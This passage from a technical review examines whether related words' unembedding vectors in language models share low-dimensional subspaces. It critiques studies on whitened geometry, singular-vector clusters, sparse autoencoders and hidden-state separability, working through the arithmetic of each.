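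Any invented hierarchy will then show the predicted right angles. Golechha and colleagues take six tokens, a to f, and call a, b and c "bleggs", with a as a special kind of blegg called a "lant". They represent "blegg" by the sum a + b + c, which does not work because, if the token vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the inner product of a + b + c with a − (a + b + c) is −2. If "blegg" is instead represented by the average (a + b + c)/3, which is closer to how Park and colleagues estimate their vectors, the corresponding inner product is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Subtracting the mean before whitening does not fix the test, because all pairs of tokens then form the same slightly obtuse angle and the inner product is still 0.

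Real vocabularies have more tokens (N) than the unembedding space has dimensions (d). Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, or about 125 tokens per dimension, so its token vectors cannot all be orthogonal. For this case, Golechha and colleagues rely on random directions being nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.022 in Gemma-2B, so they expect invented hierarchies to satisfy the relations up to errors of about this size.

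Part of this conclusion holds even though trained vectors are not random. Whitening fixes the sum of the squared inner products over all pairs of tokens at N²d. If the whitened vectors have roughly equal lengths, the typical cosine must be about 1/√d for any unembedding matrix, trained or not. The near-orthogonality of most tokens therefore results from whitening. But this is an average over about 33 billion pairs, so a few hundred animal words can still overlap strongly with each other.

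The argument about polytopes holds without that qualification. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and in 2,048 dimensions a few randomly chosen points practically always form a simplex. Park and colleagues also fitted the corners to the same words that appear in the plots, so it is unsurprising that the words gather near their own corners. The five nonsense categories look just as tidy for this reason.

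### Orthogonality and held-out words

Park and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply, but the conference version of their paper includes controls relevant to the objection, and their results partly support it.

With shuffled vectors and the full word lists, the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference is also close to 0. Park and colleagues explain in an appendix that the words on the mammal list are also on the animal list, and if the word vectors are nearly orthogonal, this overlap alone produces the right angle, as with "lant" and "blegg". The result on the full lists is therefore not evidence of semantic structure.

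They also replaced the true parent with a randomly selected concept and found that the cosine was far from 0. They take this as evidence that high dimensionality is not responsible for the right angles, but the control does not support that conclusion. If p and c are unrelated vectors of equal length, and hence nearly orthogonal, the cosine between p and c − p is about −0.71. A random parent would therefore give a cosine far from 0 even in a space with no semantic structure.

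The third control is better. Park and colleagues re-estimated each vector from 70% of its words, drawn independently for each group, so about 30% of the words used for the mammal vector were no longer used for the animal vector. The cosine stayed close to 0 with the real vectors, but with shuffled vectors it now moved away from 0, to around −0.2 for some groups.

The shift is about the size expected. If the concept vectors are plain averages and the shuffled word vectors are orthogonal, the expected cosine is −0.3/√(r − 0.4), where r is the number of words in the parent group divided by the number in the child group. This gives −0.24 for r = 2 and −0.19 for r = 3. For the cosine between the real vectors to stay near 0, the mammal words that did not contribute to the animal vector must project onto it about as strongly as those that did. The cosine therefore stays near 0 because the animal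 vector predicts held-out animal words, so the right angle adds little evidence beyond the held-out test.

Golechha and colleagues reproduced the plots of right angles and polytopes, but their experiments do not undermine the prediction of held-out words. There is no reason to expect a vector computed from a hundred unrelated objects to fit another one, and Park and colleagues' shuffled scores of about 0 confirm this. The similarity between neighbouring groups in WordNet also survives the objection. The simplices and the right angles on the full lists should not count as evidence.

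The results suggest that words in a category share a component that extends to new members, though spelling variants may account for some of the effect. This is weaker than reading (b), because a word's vector can have the expected projection onto one direction without lying largely within the span of its relatives. The shares inferred from the intervention test are only a few per cent. Evidence for (c) would have to show that the rest of each word's vector also falls in a small subspace, which the experiment did not measure.

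### Directions between languages

Later work has kept the whitened space. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from it, and Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply it to languages in *When Language Representations Interact*. They studied all 28 pairs among eight languages, four Germanic (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the vectors of words and their translations, using only single-token words.

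As in the earlier work on contrasts, each translation pair was projected onto a direction computed from the other pairs. In Qwen3-4B, these projections were mostly positive, while those of random word pairs centred on zero. The effect was strong for English and French and weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. The directions also applied to running text. Final states from French and Spanish Wikipedia passages separated clearly along directions that involve either language, but overlapped along the male/female direction.

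Most pairs of directions without a language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening can produce near-orthogonality in a high-dimensional space, so they focus on the exceptions, which tend to involve related languages. This is a more sensible use of the causal inner product, since whitening does not explain the exceptions. But some of them have simpler causes than the languages being related. The directions from English to French and from English to German both subtract English words, which would give them a cosine of about 0.5 even if the three languages had nothing in common. Related languages also share spellings, and a word that Spanish and Portuguese spell identically may be the same token in both.

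Marinov and colleagues also report that the four Germanic languages form a three-dimensional simplex, approximately orthogonal to a vector for the whole family. Four points in general position always form such a simplex, and the word list for the family contains the lists for its members, so both findings are open to the objection that Golechha and colleagues raised. The leave-one-out projections are better evidence, but they concern what changes between translations rather than what words with related meanings have in common. Adding the directions shifted the log-odds between words for many contrasts, but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

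## Structure found without word lists

Researchers who start from a word list can find only the groups that someone thought to write down. Others start from a model's whole table of token vectors and look for structure before naming any concept. Their findings are direct evidence about the unembedding space if the table is the unembedding matrix or a tied matrix used for both input and output. Findings about a separate input matrix are only indirect evidence.

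### Neighbouring tokens and intrinsic dimension

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared models within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Most of these models use the same matrix for input and unembedding, but some Llama 3 models have separate matrices, and for those they examined both. In each model, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of the same 20,000 random tokens, then correlated these similarities across models. In the Llama models with separate matrices, the correlations were high for the unembedding vectors and low for the input vectors, which is another reason not to apply findings about one matrix to the other.

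They then turned to each token's surroundings with locally linear embedding. This method approximates a token's vector by a weighted sum of its k nearest neighbours:

minimise ‖w_t − Σ a_j w_j‖², where j runs over the k neighbours and the weights a_j add up to 1

With k = 10, most tokens had similar weights in the different Llama 3 models, for both unembedding and input vectors. This doesn't establish reading (b), that a word's vector lies largely within the span of its relatives, because the comparison covers only the weights and not how well the weighted sums fit. For example, if a token and its ten neighbours all have orthogonal vectors of length 1, the best weights are 1/10 each and the squared error is 1.1, which is more than the squared length of the token's vector. Two models with the same ten neighbours would then have identical weights, even though the neighbours reproduce none of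 the token's vector. The similar weights therefore show that the same tokens are close to each other across the models, but not how much their vectors overlap.

Lee and colleagues also measured intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even in a 1,000-dimensional space. For each token, they applied principal component analysis (PCA) to its 1,200 nearest neighbours. PCA subtracts the mean of a set of points and finds the orthogonal directions along which the points vary most. They then counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variance. The table gives some of their results for GPT-2 medium, a tied model with 1,024 dimensions.

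| Token | Intrinsic dimension | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| police | 577 | cops, Officers, NYPD |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| Random vectors | 605 ± 7.3 | ranch, aval, neighb |
| Pharma | 613 | Pharmaceutical, Drug, Doctors |
| Z | 616 | ze, zag, zig |
| ussed | 633 | uss, USS, Magikarp |

Tokens with lower values often have neighbours with related meanings, while those with higher values tend to have neighbours that share letters or have no obvious connection. Lee and colleagues judged this by eye and describe the pattern as rough. The value for "Nissan" is within the spread of the random vectors' values, and "Pharma" has a coherent set of neighbours even though its value is above that spread.

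The values are also low only relative to each other. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, Gaussian random points, which have no structure, scored 611, so a figure near 600 does not by itself show compression. Twelve hundred points are too few to vary equally in a thousand directions, so some directions account for more of the variance by chance.

The size of the neighbourhood is also a problem. No vocabulary contains 1,200 car makers, so most of the tokens used to compute the figure for "Nissan" must be something else. Numbers are the most convincing case, because GPT-2 has enough tokens containing a digit (1,694) to fill a neighbourhood of this size.

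### Curved groups and stratified spaces

In an earlier study, *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) estimated the dimension of the space around a given token by counting how many tokens lie within a distance r of it. If tokens fill an n-dimensional region evenly, this count grows in proportion to rⁿ, so the slope of its logarithm against log r estimates n. In the 768-dimensional version of GPT-2, the median estimate was 15.8 for tokens that contain a digit and 498 for all others.

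If a slope of 498 held throughout, the count would rise from 10 tokens to 50,000 while the radius grew by less than 2%. Nearly all tokens would then be about equally far away, as orthogonal vectors of equal length are. With a slope of 15.8, the radius would have to grow by about 70% for the same increase in tokens.

For many tokens, the slope changes abruptly at certain distances. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the tokens do not form a manifold, which would look like flat space of the same dimension around every point. They propose a stratified space, which joins pieces of different dimension, like a string glued to a sheet of paper. They studied only input embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for output, but the other two models, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, do not, so their much lower medians (10.5 and 5.6 for tokens without digits) are weak evidence about unembedding vectors.

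Robinson and colleagues estimate that the pieces of the stratified space are curved. A flat piece would lie within its own linear subspace, but the vectors in a curved piece can span many dimensions even when its intrinsic dimension is low.

For example, the vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 could lie in a ten-dimensional space made up of five planes at right angles to each other, each containing a circle of the same size. As the numbers rise, the vector goes once round the first circle, twice round the second, and so on up to five times round the fifth. All hundred vectors then lie on one closed curve. Each vector differs from the average of its two neighbours by only about 3% of its length, so a small section of the curve looks like a straight line. But the full set spreads evenly over all ten dimensions, and any nine-dimensional subspace misses 10% of the vectors' total squared length.

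The example also shows that the choice of words used to form the span can matter a lot. The vectors for 24 and 26 capture nearly all of the vector for 25, while those for 0 and 50 capture none of it. Reading (b) would hold for the full list of numbers, but the span of two distant numbers would not help find the rest.

GPT-2 may be a real example of this. The counting method finds about 16 dimensions, while PCA finds about 500. Curvature could explain the gap, but so could the differences in GPT-2 model size and neighbourhood width between the two measurements.

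### Word clusters from singular vectors

Neighbourhood methods describe one token's surroundings at a time. The singular value decomposition (SVD) instead finds directions that matter across the whole vocabulary. It writes the unembedding matrix as

W_U = USVᵀ

The columns of V, the right singular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, are orthogonal directions of length 1 in the model's d-dimensional space. The unembedding vectors have more total squared length along v₁ than along any other direction. Among the directions orthogonal to v₁, they have the most along v₂, and the rest follow in the same way. The singular values s₁, s₂, …, on the diagonal of S, are the square roots of these totals. Each column of U gives every token a score, such that

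w_t · v_i = s_i × U[t, i]

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with vectors (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1). Then v₁ is (1, 0) and v₂ is (0, 1), and the tokens' squared components sum to 12 along v₁ and 2 along v₂. The first direction accounts for 86% of the total squared length, but the tokens differ only along the second, because v₁ is the direction of their mean and all three have a component of 2 along it.

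In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) decomposed the output matrices of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each of the first 30 singular vectors, Miyashita listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores and computed the average cosine between their unembedding vectors. The table shows some of the clusters.

| Model | Highest-scoring tokens | Average cosine |
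|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | English words printed with the old long s | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Korean characters (several vectors) | 0.62 to 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | French plural adjectives ("sauvages", "actuels") | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | punctuation, "and", "the", "to" | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | adverbs ("obviously", "inevitably") | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | software terms ("Arguments", "Dependencies") | 0.19 |
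| GPT-OSS-120B | categories and attributes ("Colours", "Ages", "Batteries") | 0.10 |

The tightest clusters reflect script, old spelling or grammar. The loosest clusters come closest to sharing a topic, but their words also have similar forms. The adverbs end in "-ly", and the software terms are capitalised plurals.

The common mean alone produces positive cosines, and Miyashita reports no average cosine for random tokens, so the lower figures are hard to interpret. Two vectors that share only a mean of 0.4 times their length have a cosine of 0.16, about as high as the software cluster's. If the mean is 0.8 times their length, the cosine is 0.64, which would match the Korean clusters.

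The lists also leave out tokens at the negative end of each axis, because Miyashita's code reads only the positive end. Which end is positive is arbitrary, since reversing both v_i and its column of scores leaves W_U unchanged. Singular vectors must also be orthogonal, while the directions for different concepts need not be, so one singular vector can mix several concepts. One singular vector of GPT-OSS-120B has "auditor", "Avatar", "vamp" and "sabot" among its top tokens. Miyashita suggests that this direction encodes authority and its subversion, but a mixture of unrelated groups seems at least as likely.

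A token can score highly on a singular vector, as on a concept vector, even when most of the squared length of the token's vector lies in other directions. The lists therefore do not support reading (c), which requires the same few singular vectors to account for most of the squared length of each member's vector.

### How frequency can pass for meaning

The first singular vector of GPT-OSS-120B favours tokens such as "and", "the" and "to". These form a grammatical class, but they are also among the most frequent tokens in English, so a list of words cannot show whether grammar or frequency explains the cluster.

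*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is about word frequency. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, for example in a search engine. When Wu and colleagues multiplied text embeddings from the final layer of language models by the unembedding matrix, the highest logits went to common words that had little to do with the passage.

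To find the directions responsible, they estimated each token's frequency p_t from a public text corpus and computed the final state whose logits come closest to log p_t across all tokens. They then removed one right singular vector at a time from this "average" state and measured the relative change in the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, removing the directions with the largest and smallest singular values changed these logits the most. They tested rare and randomly chosen tokens only in the Qwen model, where the logits of those tokens were much less sensitive to these directions.

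It may seem odd that directions with tiny singular values matter. The reason is that the average state has a component of (u_i · log p)/s_i along v_i, where u_i is the i-th column of U and log p lists the log frequencies of all tokens. Removing it therefore changes the logit of t by

U[t, i] × (u_i · log p)

and the singular value cancels. What counts is how closely a direction's token scores follow log frequency.

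Part of the effect at the largest singular values may still come from the common mean. All log frequencies are negative, so log p contains a large constant part that does not affect probabilities. Moving along the common mean can largely reproduce this part. The measure also divides by the size of the logits, so the same shift would look 3.5 times as large for a token that makes up 1% of a text (log frequency −4.6) as for one that occurs once in ten million tokens (−16.1). Subtracting the mean from the unembedding vectors and from log p before the test would remove this ambiguity.

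Wu and colleagues also tested text embeddings with these directions removed. The table gives average scores on 49 benchmark datasets for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each change removes half of the 896 dimensions in the model's vectors.

| Directions removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.07 |
| Both ends of the spectrum | 54.57 |
| Smallest singular values | 53.19 |
| Random half of the coordinates | 49.27 |
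| Largest singular values | 47.53 |
| Middle of the spectrum | 47.13 |

Removing only the directions with the largest singular values made the embeddings worse, so these directions must carry useful information about meaning as well as frequency. Most of the benefit came from removing the directions with the smallest singular values. The subspace that Wu and colleagues filter out has 448 dimensions, which is far from low-dimensional. The benchmark also tests whole passages, so its results are only indirect evidence about the vectors of single words.

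The study nevertheless supports the suspicion, raised by the 18-word test, that words can share part of their vectors because they are similarly common. Subtracting the mean vector does not remove this shared part, because the frequency component differs between common and rare tokens. Instead of matching the control words for frequency, an experimenter could find the directions that predict frequency and remove them from every vector.

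### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each vector as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Unlike an SVD, it can find more directions than the space has dimensions. The features need not be orthogonal, so a word's vector can combine several that overlap.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) adds a second level of features to the sparse autoencoder. Each top-level feature has its own low-dimensional subspace with a small set of sub-features, at most one of which contributes when the top-level feature is active. The design follows Park and colleagues' account of hierarchies, in which "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Muchane and colleagues mainly applied the design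 to the residual stream, but also trained it on the unembedding matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They left out about 70,000 rare or meaningless tokens, whitened the vectors of the remaining 186,032, and limited each token to five of 2,048 top-level features.

The features often make sense. The weights for "Chicago" were:

- 0.41 on a feature for cities (Toronto, Atlanta, Mumbai)
- 0.13 on one for "American"
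- 0.12 on one for US states, with a sub-feature for Iowa and Kansas
- 0.11 on one for "Chrom" and "Chrome"
- 0.09 on one for the letters "il"

Meaning and spelling thus appear in the same vector. If the vectors and features have length 1 and these five features are roughly orthogonal, the features account for about a fifth of the squared length of "Chicago", and the city feature alone accounts for 17%. This shared component is substantial, but most of the vector lies outside these features.

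Muchane and colleagues report that without whitening, the features were completely different and had no coherent meaning. They treat this as evidence that the ordinary inner product does not fit the geometry of the unembedding space. However, they offer only selected examples with no numerical score, and they did not tune the training for either version.

The failure could also come from the training objective. An autoencoder minimises squared error, so it learns features for the directions in which the vectors are longest. In Miyashita's decomposition of Gemma-2-2B, the first singular value is 410 and the second 107, so the first direction holds nearly 15 times as much squared length as the second. Whitening evens out such differences. A semantic component could therefore be present in the original vectors but too small for the autoencoder to learn.

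The hierarchy is weaker evidence for low-dimensional subspaces than it may seem, because the architecture assigns a small subspace to every top-level feature in advance. The result also may not hold for the original vectors, because whitening changes the shares of squared length.

### Concepts as cells

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, represent a concept as a region rather than a direction or subspace. The region for a token contains every final state h for which that token has the highest logit. In a model without output biases, the squared distance from h to half the unembedding vector satisfies

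‖h − w_t/2‖² − ‖w_t‖²/4 = ‖h‖² − w_t · h

Since ‖h‖² is the same for all tokens, the token with the highest logit is the one with the smallest left-hand side. This rule divides the space into cells that form a Laguerre-Voronoi diagram. Each h lies in the cell of the token for which the squared distance from h to w_t/2, minus ‖w_t‖²/4, is smallest. A category such as "pet" is then the union of the cells for "dog", "cat" and its other members.

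The description of final states as cells, each containing the states that give one token the highest logit, is exact, but it applies to any unembedding matrix, including a random one. It also concerns final states, whereas the claim about related words concerns the unembedding vectors. The two are connected because the boundary between the cells of tokens s and t lies where (w_s − w_t) · h = 0. If all the vectors in a category lay in an r-dimensional subspace, only the part of h inside that subspace would affect which member of the category had the highest logit. The cells are therefore compatible with such subspaces, but they would exist without them too, so they aren't evidence either way.

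Ma and Wolfinger also use the cells to detect hierarchies. They score how far one token "dominates" another by subtracting the squared distance between their cell centres from the difference between their allowances. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2, the method recovered hierarchical relations with an accuracy of 73% among animals and 88% among plants, against about 50% for a random baseline. For words about cognition, the accuracy was only 59%. Word frequency may again contribute to these results. The distance is the same in both directions, so only the allowances determine which of two tokens dominates the other more, and without biases the allowances depend only on the lengths of the vectors. Length correlates with frequency in the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained, and general words such as "animal" are often more common than specific ones.

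A second experiment allows a comparison of whitened and original vectors. Ma and Wolfinger trained linear classifiers to separate animal words from plant words, and event words from cognition words, using several representations of each word. Their own representation appends one coordinate to the centre of the cell, equal to minus the token's output bias. Gemma-2-2B has no output biases, so the extra coordinate is zero and the representation is half the original unembedding vector.

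| Gemma-2-2B: error rate | Animals and plants | Events and cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened unembedding vectors | 8.7% | 21.8% |
| Cell representation | 10.8% | 20.6% |
| Either, with the categories shuffled | about 50% | 49 to 50% |

The differences between the two representations are no larger than the variation between runs, so neither is clearly better. The original vectors therefore contain about as much usable information about these categories as the whitened vectors, even though Muchane and colleagues' autoencoder found no meaningful features in the originals. But a linear classifier can succeed if the two groups differ along a single direction, so its success does not establish reading (b) or (c).

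## Evidence from hidden states

Yang and colleagues cite two studies in support of shared subspaces, but both measured hidden states, not unembedding vectors. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared how models represent abstracts from six scientific fields. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recognise texts about sixteen concepts.

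A hidden state is the residual stream at one token position after a given layer, so it depends on the whole text up to that point. The hidden state at the word "bank" differs between a text about rivers and a text about loans, and it changes from layer to layer, while the unembedding vector of "bank" is the same row of W_U in every text. The model multiplies only the state after the last layer by W_U.

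### Separating scientific topics

Saglam and colleagues ran arXiv abstracts through 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 (768 dimensions) to the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3 (5,120 dimensions). The abstracts covered computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics, with 14,560 to 20,000 per topic. They recorded the hidden state at each abstract's last token for 12 layers of each model, or 8 for the smallest GPT-2. This produced 768 sets of hidden states, one for each topic at each of the 128 recorded layers.

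Six topics form 15 pairs. For each pair, they fitted a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that divides two groups with the widest margin. If x_i is a hidden state and y_i is +1 for one topic and −1 for the other, the machine solves

minimise ‖v‖² subject to y_i(v · x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every i

Saglam and colleagues penalized errors so heavily that the classifier would avoid them wherever possible, and counted a pair as linearly separable if the classifier made no errors. The table gives results for each model's best layer.

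| Model | Dimensions | Separable pairs (of 15) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 5,120 | 15 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4,096 | 15 | 100% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 3,584 | 14 | 99.84% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 2,304 | 13 | 99.70% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 8 | 98.70% |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 0 | 96.68% |

The hardest pair to separate was computer science and electrical engineering, which share subjects such as control systems. In most models, the topics became easier to separate towards the last layers.

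The accuracies are measured on the same states used to fit the classifier, so chance is higher than 50%. With 40,000 states in 4,096 dimensions and randomly assigned labels, a least-squares classifier would get about 63% right. The reported accuracies are far higher, so the models represent the topics differently.

To test whether a few technical terms explain the result, Saglam and colleagues masked the rarest words, using a frequency list of 333,333 English words. Accuracy stayed high until the masking threshold reached 50 to 60%. In an example abstract about reinforcement learning, the 10% threshold removes only "Markovity", while at 50% a reader can no longer tell which field the abstract comes from. They conclude that the models also use cues such as sentence structure and typical phrasing, but acknowledge that the method misses words like "genome", which are common in one field but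 rare in others. If they are right about the other cues, the result depends even less on the vectors of topic words.

### Why separability does not imply low dimension

Saglam and colleagues changed the phrase "low-dimensional linear subspaces" in their study's title to "linearly separable representations", which is a different claim. Yang and colleagues cite the study under its original title.

Linear separability and low dimensionality do not imply each other. If two solid balls of radius 1 in a 4,096-dimensional space have centres 3 apart, a flat boundary halfway between the centres separates them perfectly, yet each ball extends equally in all 4,096 dimensions. Two circles with the same centre lie in a single plane, but no straight line in that plane separates them.

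Having many dimensions can even make arbitrary groups separable. In a plane, a straight line can separate three points into any two groups, as long as the points do not all lie on one line. In general, a flat boundary in d dimensions can separate any two groups that contain at most d + 1 points in total, if the points are in general position (in a plane, no three on a line). With random labels, the chance of separation is still one half at 2(d + 1) points.

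This is why Saglam and colleagues left out economics and quantitative finance. Each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts, fewer than some of the models have dimensions. Separability depends on the combined size of both groups, so a small group paired with a large one need not be separable. But the precaution was sensible, because two groups of just under 4,000 would almost certainly be separable in Mistral Small 3 even with random labels.

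The remaining topics do not have this problem. The smallest pair, electrical engineering and biology, has 31,324 abstracts, about three times the 10,242 at which random labels would have an even chance of being linearly separable in Mistral Small 3. The separability is therefore a real finding, but it does not show how many dimensions each topic occupies.

### How many dimensions a topic occupies

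Saglam and colleagues separately measured the dimension of a topic's hidden states by counting the principal components needed to account for 90% of their variance. This count was often below 10% of the model's number of dimensions. They show the results for physics as an example.

This is real compression, because twenty thousand points spread evenly through 4,096 dimensions would need more than three quarters of the components. But 10% of the components is still about 410 dimensions, while the labels of a classification task span between two and six in the datasets that Yang and colleagues use. The states also span the whole space, because no singular value is zero. Saglam and colleagues inspected some of the smaller components by hand and found that they reflected subfields, such as condensed matter versus particle physics.

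It is also unclear whether the compression is related to physics. The obvious control would be a random mixture of abstracts from all six fields. If it needed about as many components, the low figure would be a general property of hidden states. Saglam and colleagues cite work that attributes low dimension to token frequency, residual connections and architectural details. Recording states at the last token could also contribute. Abstracts usually end with a full stop, so most of the recorded states belong to the same token and precede similar continuations, such as a line break.

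In the Llama models, the states are most compressed in the middle layers, but the topics are most separable in the last layer.

### Gaussian clouds of concept vectors

Zhao and colleagues start from a practical problem. If one trains a linear classifier to recognise a concept, its weights give a direction for that concept, but the direction varies with the training texts. They therefore describe each concept by a distribution of directions. They studied 16 concepts, four each from sports events, populated places, animals and film genres, in Gemma-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. For each concept, the procedure is as follows:

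1. GPT-4o writes 5,000 texts about the concept and 5,000 texts that are not about it.
2. The model under study reads each text, and Zhao and colleagues record the hidden state at the last token, mostly from the second-to-last layer.
3. They draw 1,000 texts of each kind, with replacement, and train a logistic-regression classifier on the hidden states. Its normalised weights are one concept vector. They repeat this 1,000 times.
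4. They compute the mean μ and the variance of each coordinate over these 1,000 vectors, which gives the Gaussian distribution N(μ, diag(σ₁², …, σ_d²)).
5. They sample 1,000 new vectors within one standard deviation of the mean.

The "Gaussian concept subspace" that Zhao and colleagues describe is a Gaussian distribution around a mean, not a linear span. If every coordinate has some variance, the distribution extends in all d dimensions.

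The procedure could not detect a low-dimensional subspace even if there were one, because the Gaussian's diagonal covariance matrix leaves out the correlations between coordinates needed to find it. Suppose the trained vectors differed only along a single line, with their first two coordinates always rising and falling together. The Gaussian would treat those coordinates as independent and spread them over a plane.

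The trained vectors look more like a single direction plus noise. Their pairwise cosines were roughly 0.8 to 0.9. If unit vectors have an average cosine of 0.85, the direction of their mean accounts for at least 85% of their squared length on average. All 1,000 classifiers drew on the same 10,000 texts, so the remainder may largely reflect which texts each classifier got rather than different aspects of the concept.

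Zhao and colleagues tested the sampled vectors in four ways. First, they found cosines above 0.93 among sampled vectors and typically 0.88 to 0.93 between sampled and trained vectors. But the sampling method alone would produce such values. If each coordinate stays within one standard deviation of its mean, only 29% of the variance remains. An average cosine of 0.85 among trained vectors then implies, for any concept, about 0.95 among sampled vectors and 0.90 between the two sets.

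Next, they used the sampled vectors as classifiers, which were about as accurate as the trained ones and sometimes better. They tested the sampled vectors on all 10,000 texts, reasoning that these vectors had not been trained on any of them. However, the mean of the distribution comes from classifiers that together had been trained on nearly every text.

In the third test, vectors for concepts in the same category generally had higher cosines than vectors for concepts in different categories, especially among sports events. This resembles the similarity that Park and colleagues found between the unembedding vectors of neighbouring WordNet groups, but here it concerns whole texts about a concept.

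Finally, they asked the smaller Llama model for angry film reviews and added a vector for joy to its hidden states. GPT-4o rated the output for joyfulness and for repetition or disorder. The table gives the average ratings at a steering strength of 0.064, one of the nine they tried.

| Vector added | Joyfulness (higher is better) | Disorder (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, within 1σ | 2.98 | 4.86 |
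| Gaussian, within 2σ | 2.46 | 6.69 |
| Gaussian, within 3σ | 2.57 | 5.63 |
| Gaussian, within 4σ | 2.22 | 5.88 |
| Gaussian, within 5σ | 1.68 | 5.90 |
| One classifier trained on all texts | 2.58 | 6.02 |
| Difference between average states | 1.25 | 6.31 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that vectors within 1σ steer best, but for each range they added the average of the sampled vectors. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, all five averages should be almost identical to μ if they averaged about a thousand vectors, as in the other tests. The differences between the first five rows would then mostly be noise in the generated reviews and their ratings. The single classifier's score for joyfulness falls well within the spread of those five rows, so the experiment does not show that a concept needs more than one direction.

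### A subspace for in-context tasks

*Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) comes closer to the setting of TSLA because it uses in-context learning. Lee and Vijayan gave six models prompts with five worked examples and a final query, on six tasks that included antonyms, country and capital, and English to French. They collected the residual stream at every token and layer, scaled each vector to length 1 and computed 30 principal components, which accounted for 40 to 90% of the variance.

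They then asked whether the answer in each example follows from the query and the separator before the answer by simple arithmetic. For each layer and component, they projected the three tokens' hidden states onto the component and fitted

a = αq + βs + γ

to 1,000 examples, where a, q and s are the coordinates of the answer, the query and the separator. The quality of the fit, R², is the share of the variance in a that the formula explains. The average of the three best values was between 0.65 and 0.99, depending on the model and task. When Lee and Vijayan shuffled the answers, it fell to 0.01 or 0.02.

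Even with a high R² along one component, the formula may not identify the answer, because most of the answer's hidden state may lie along other components. The component also might not represent the task. It could instead track whether an example came first or fifth in the prompt, in which case the three tokens of an example would have similar coordinates and shuffling the answers would still destroy the match. In a second control, Lee and Vijayan replaced the answers with neutral tokens from the same prompt, such as line breaks, and R² was again close to 0. Properties of the whole prompt are therefore unlikely to explain the fit, but this control rules out an effect of position only if each replacement token came from the same example as the answer it replaced.

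They also changed the hidden state at the last separator, in five layers of four models. Pushing it along the three components with the highest R² changed the answer in 96 to 100% of prompts for Pythia-12B, GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-J-6B. An equally large push along the three components with the lowest R² did so in 1 to 25%. In Gemma-3-27B, the high-R² push changed about 70% of answers on two tasks and the low-R² push changed 2% or less, but for matching products to companies the figures were 9% and 6%. The high-R² components usually matter for the model's answer, but pushing along them could change it by disrupting the task rather than by altering a step in the calculation.

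These are directions in which hidden states vary within a prompt, mostly well before the last layer. Lee and Vijayan did not compare them with the unembedding vectors of the answer words, so those vectors could span hundreds of dimensions even if the task subspace in the residual stream has only three.

### From hidden states to word vectors

Hidden states constrain unembedding vectors in one way. When "quark" is a likely next word in a physics text, its unembedding vector must have a high inner product with the final state h compared with the vectors of other words. If the final states of physics texts share a direction u, physics words can meet this condition by having a larger component along u than other words do.

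That component can be small. Suppose all unembedding vectors have length 1, each physics word has a component of 0.3 along u, and the rest of its vector is orthogonal to u and to every other word's vector. If h is 50u, each physics word has a logit of 15. A word with no component along u has a logit of 0, which makes it over three million times less probable than any physics word. The hidden states lie on a single line, and the model separates physics words from other words almost perfectly, but the span of 17 physics words' vectors captures only about 6% of the squared length of an eighteenth physics word's vector.

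The same holds if the final states of a topic fill an r-dimensional subspace rather than a line. Only the part of a word's vector inside this subspace affects the word's logits in texts on that topic. Those texts don't constrain the rest of the vector, which can affect the word's logits in other contexts. For example, "quark" is also a soft cheese, so its vector must also produce suitable logits in recipes.

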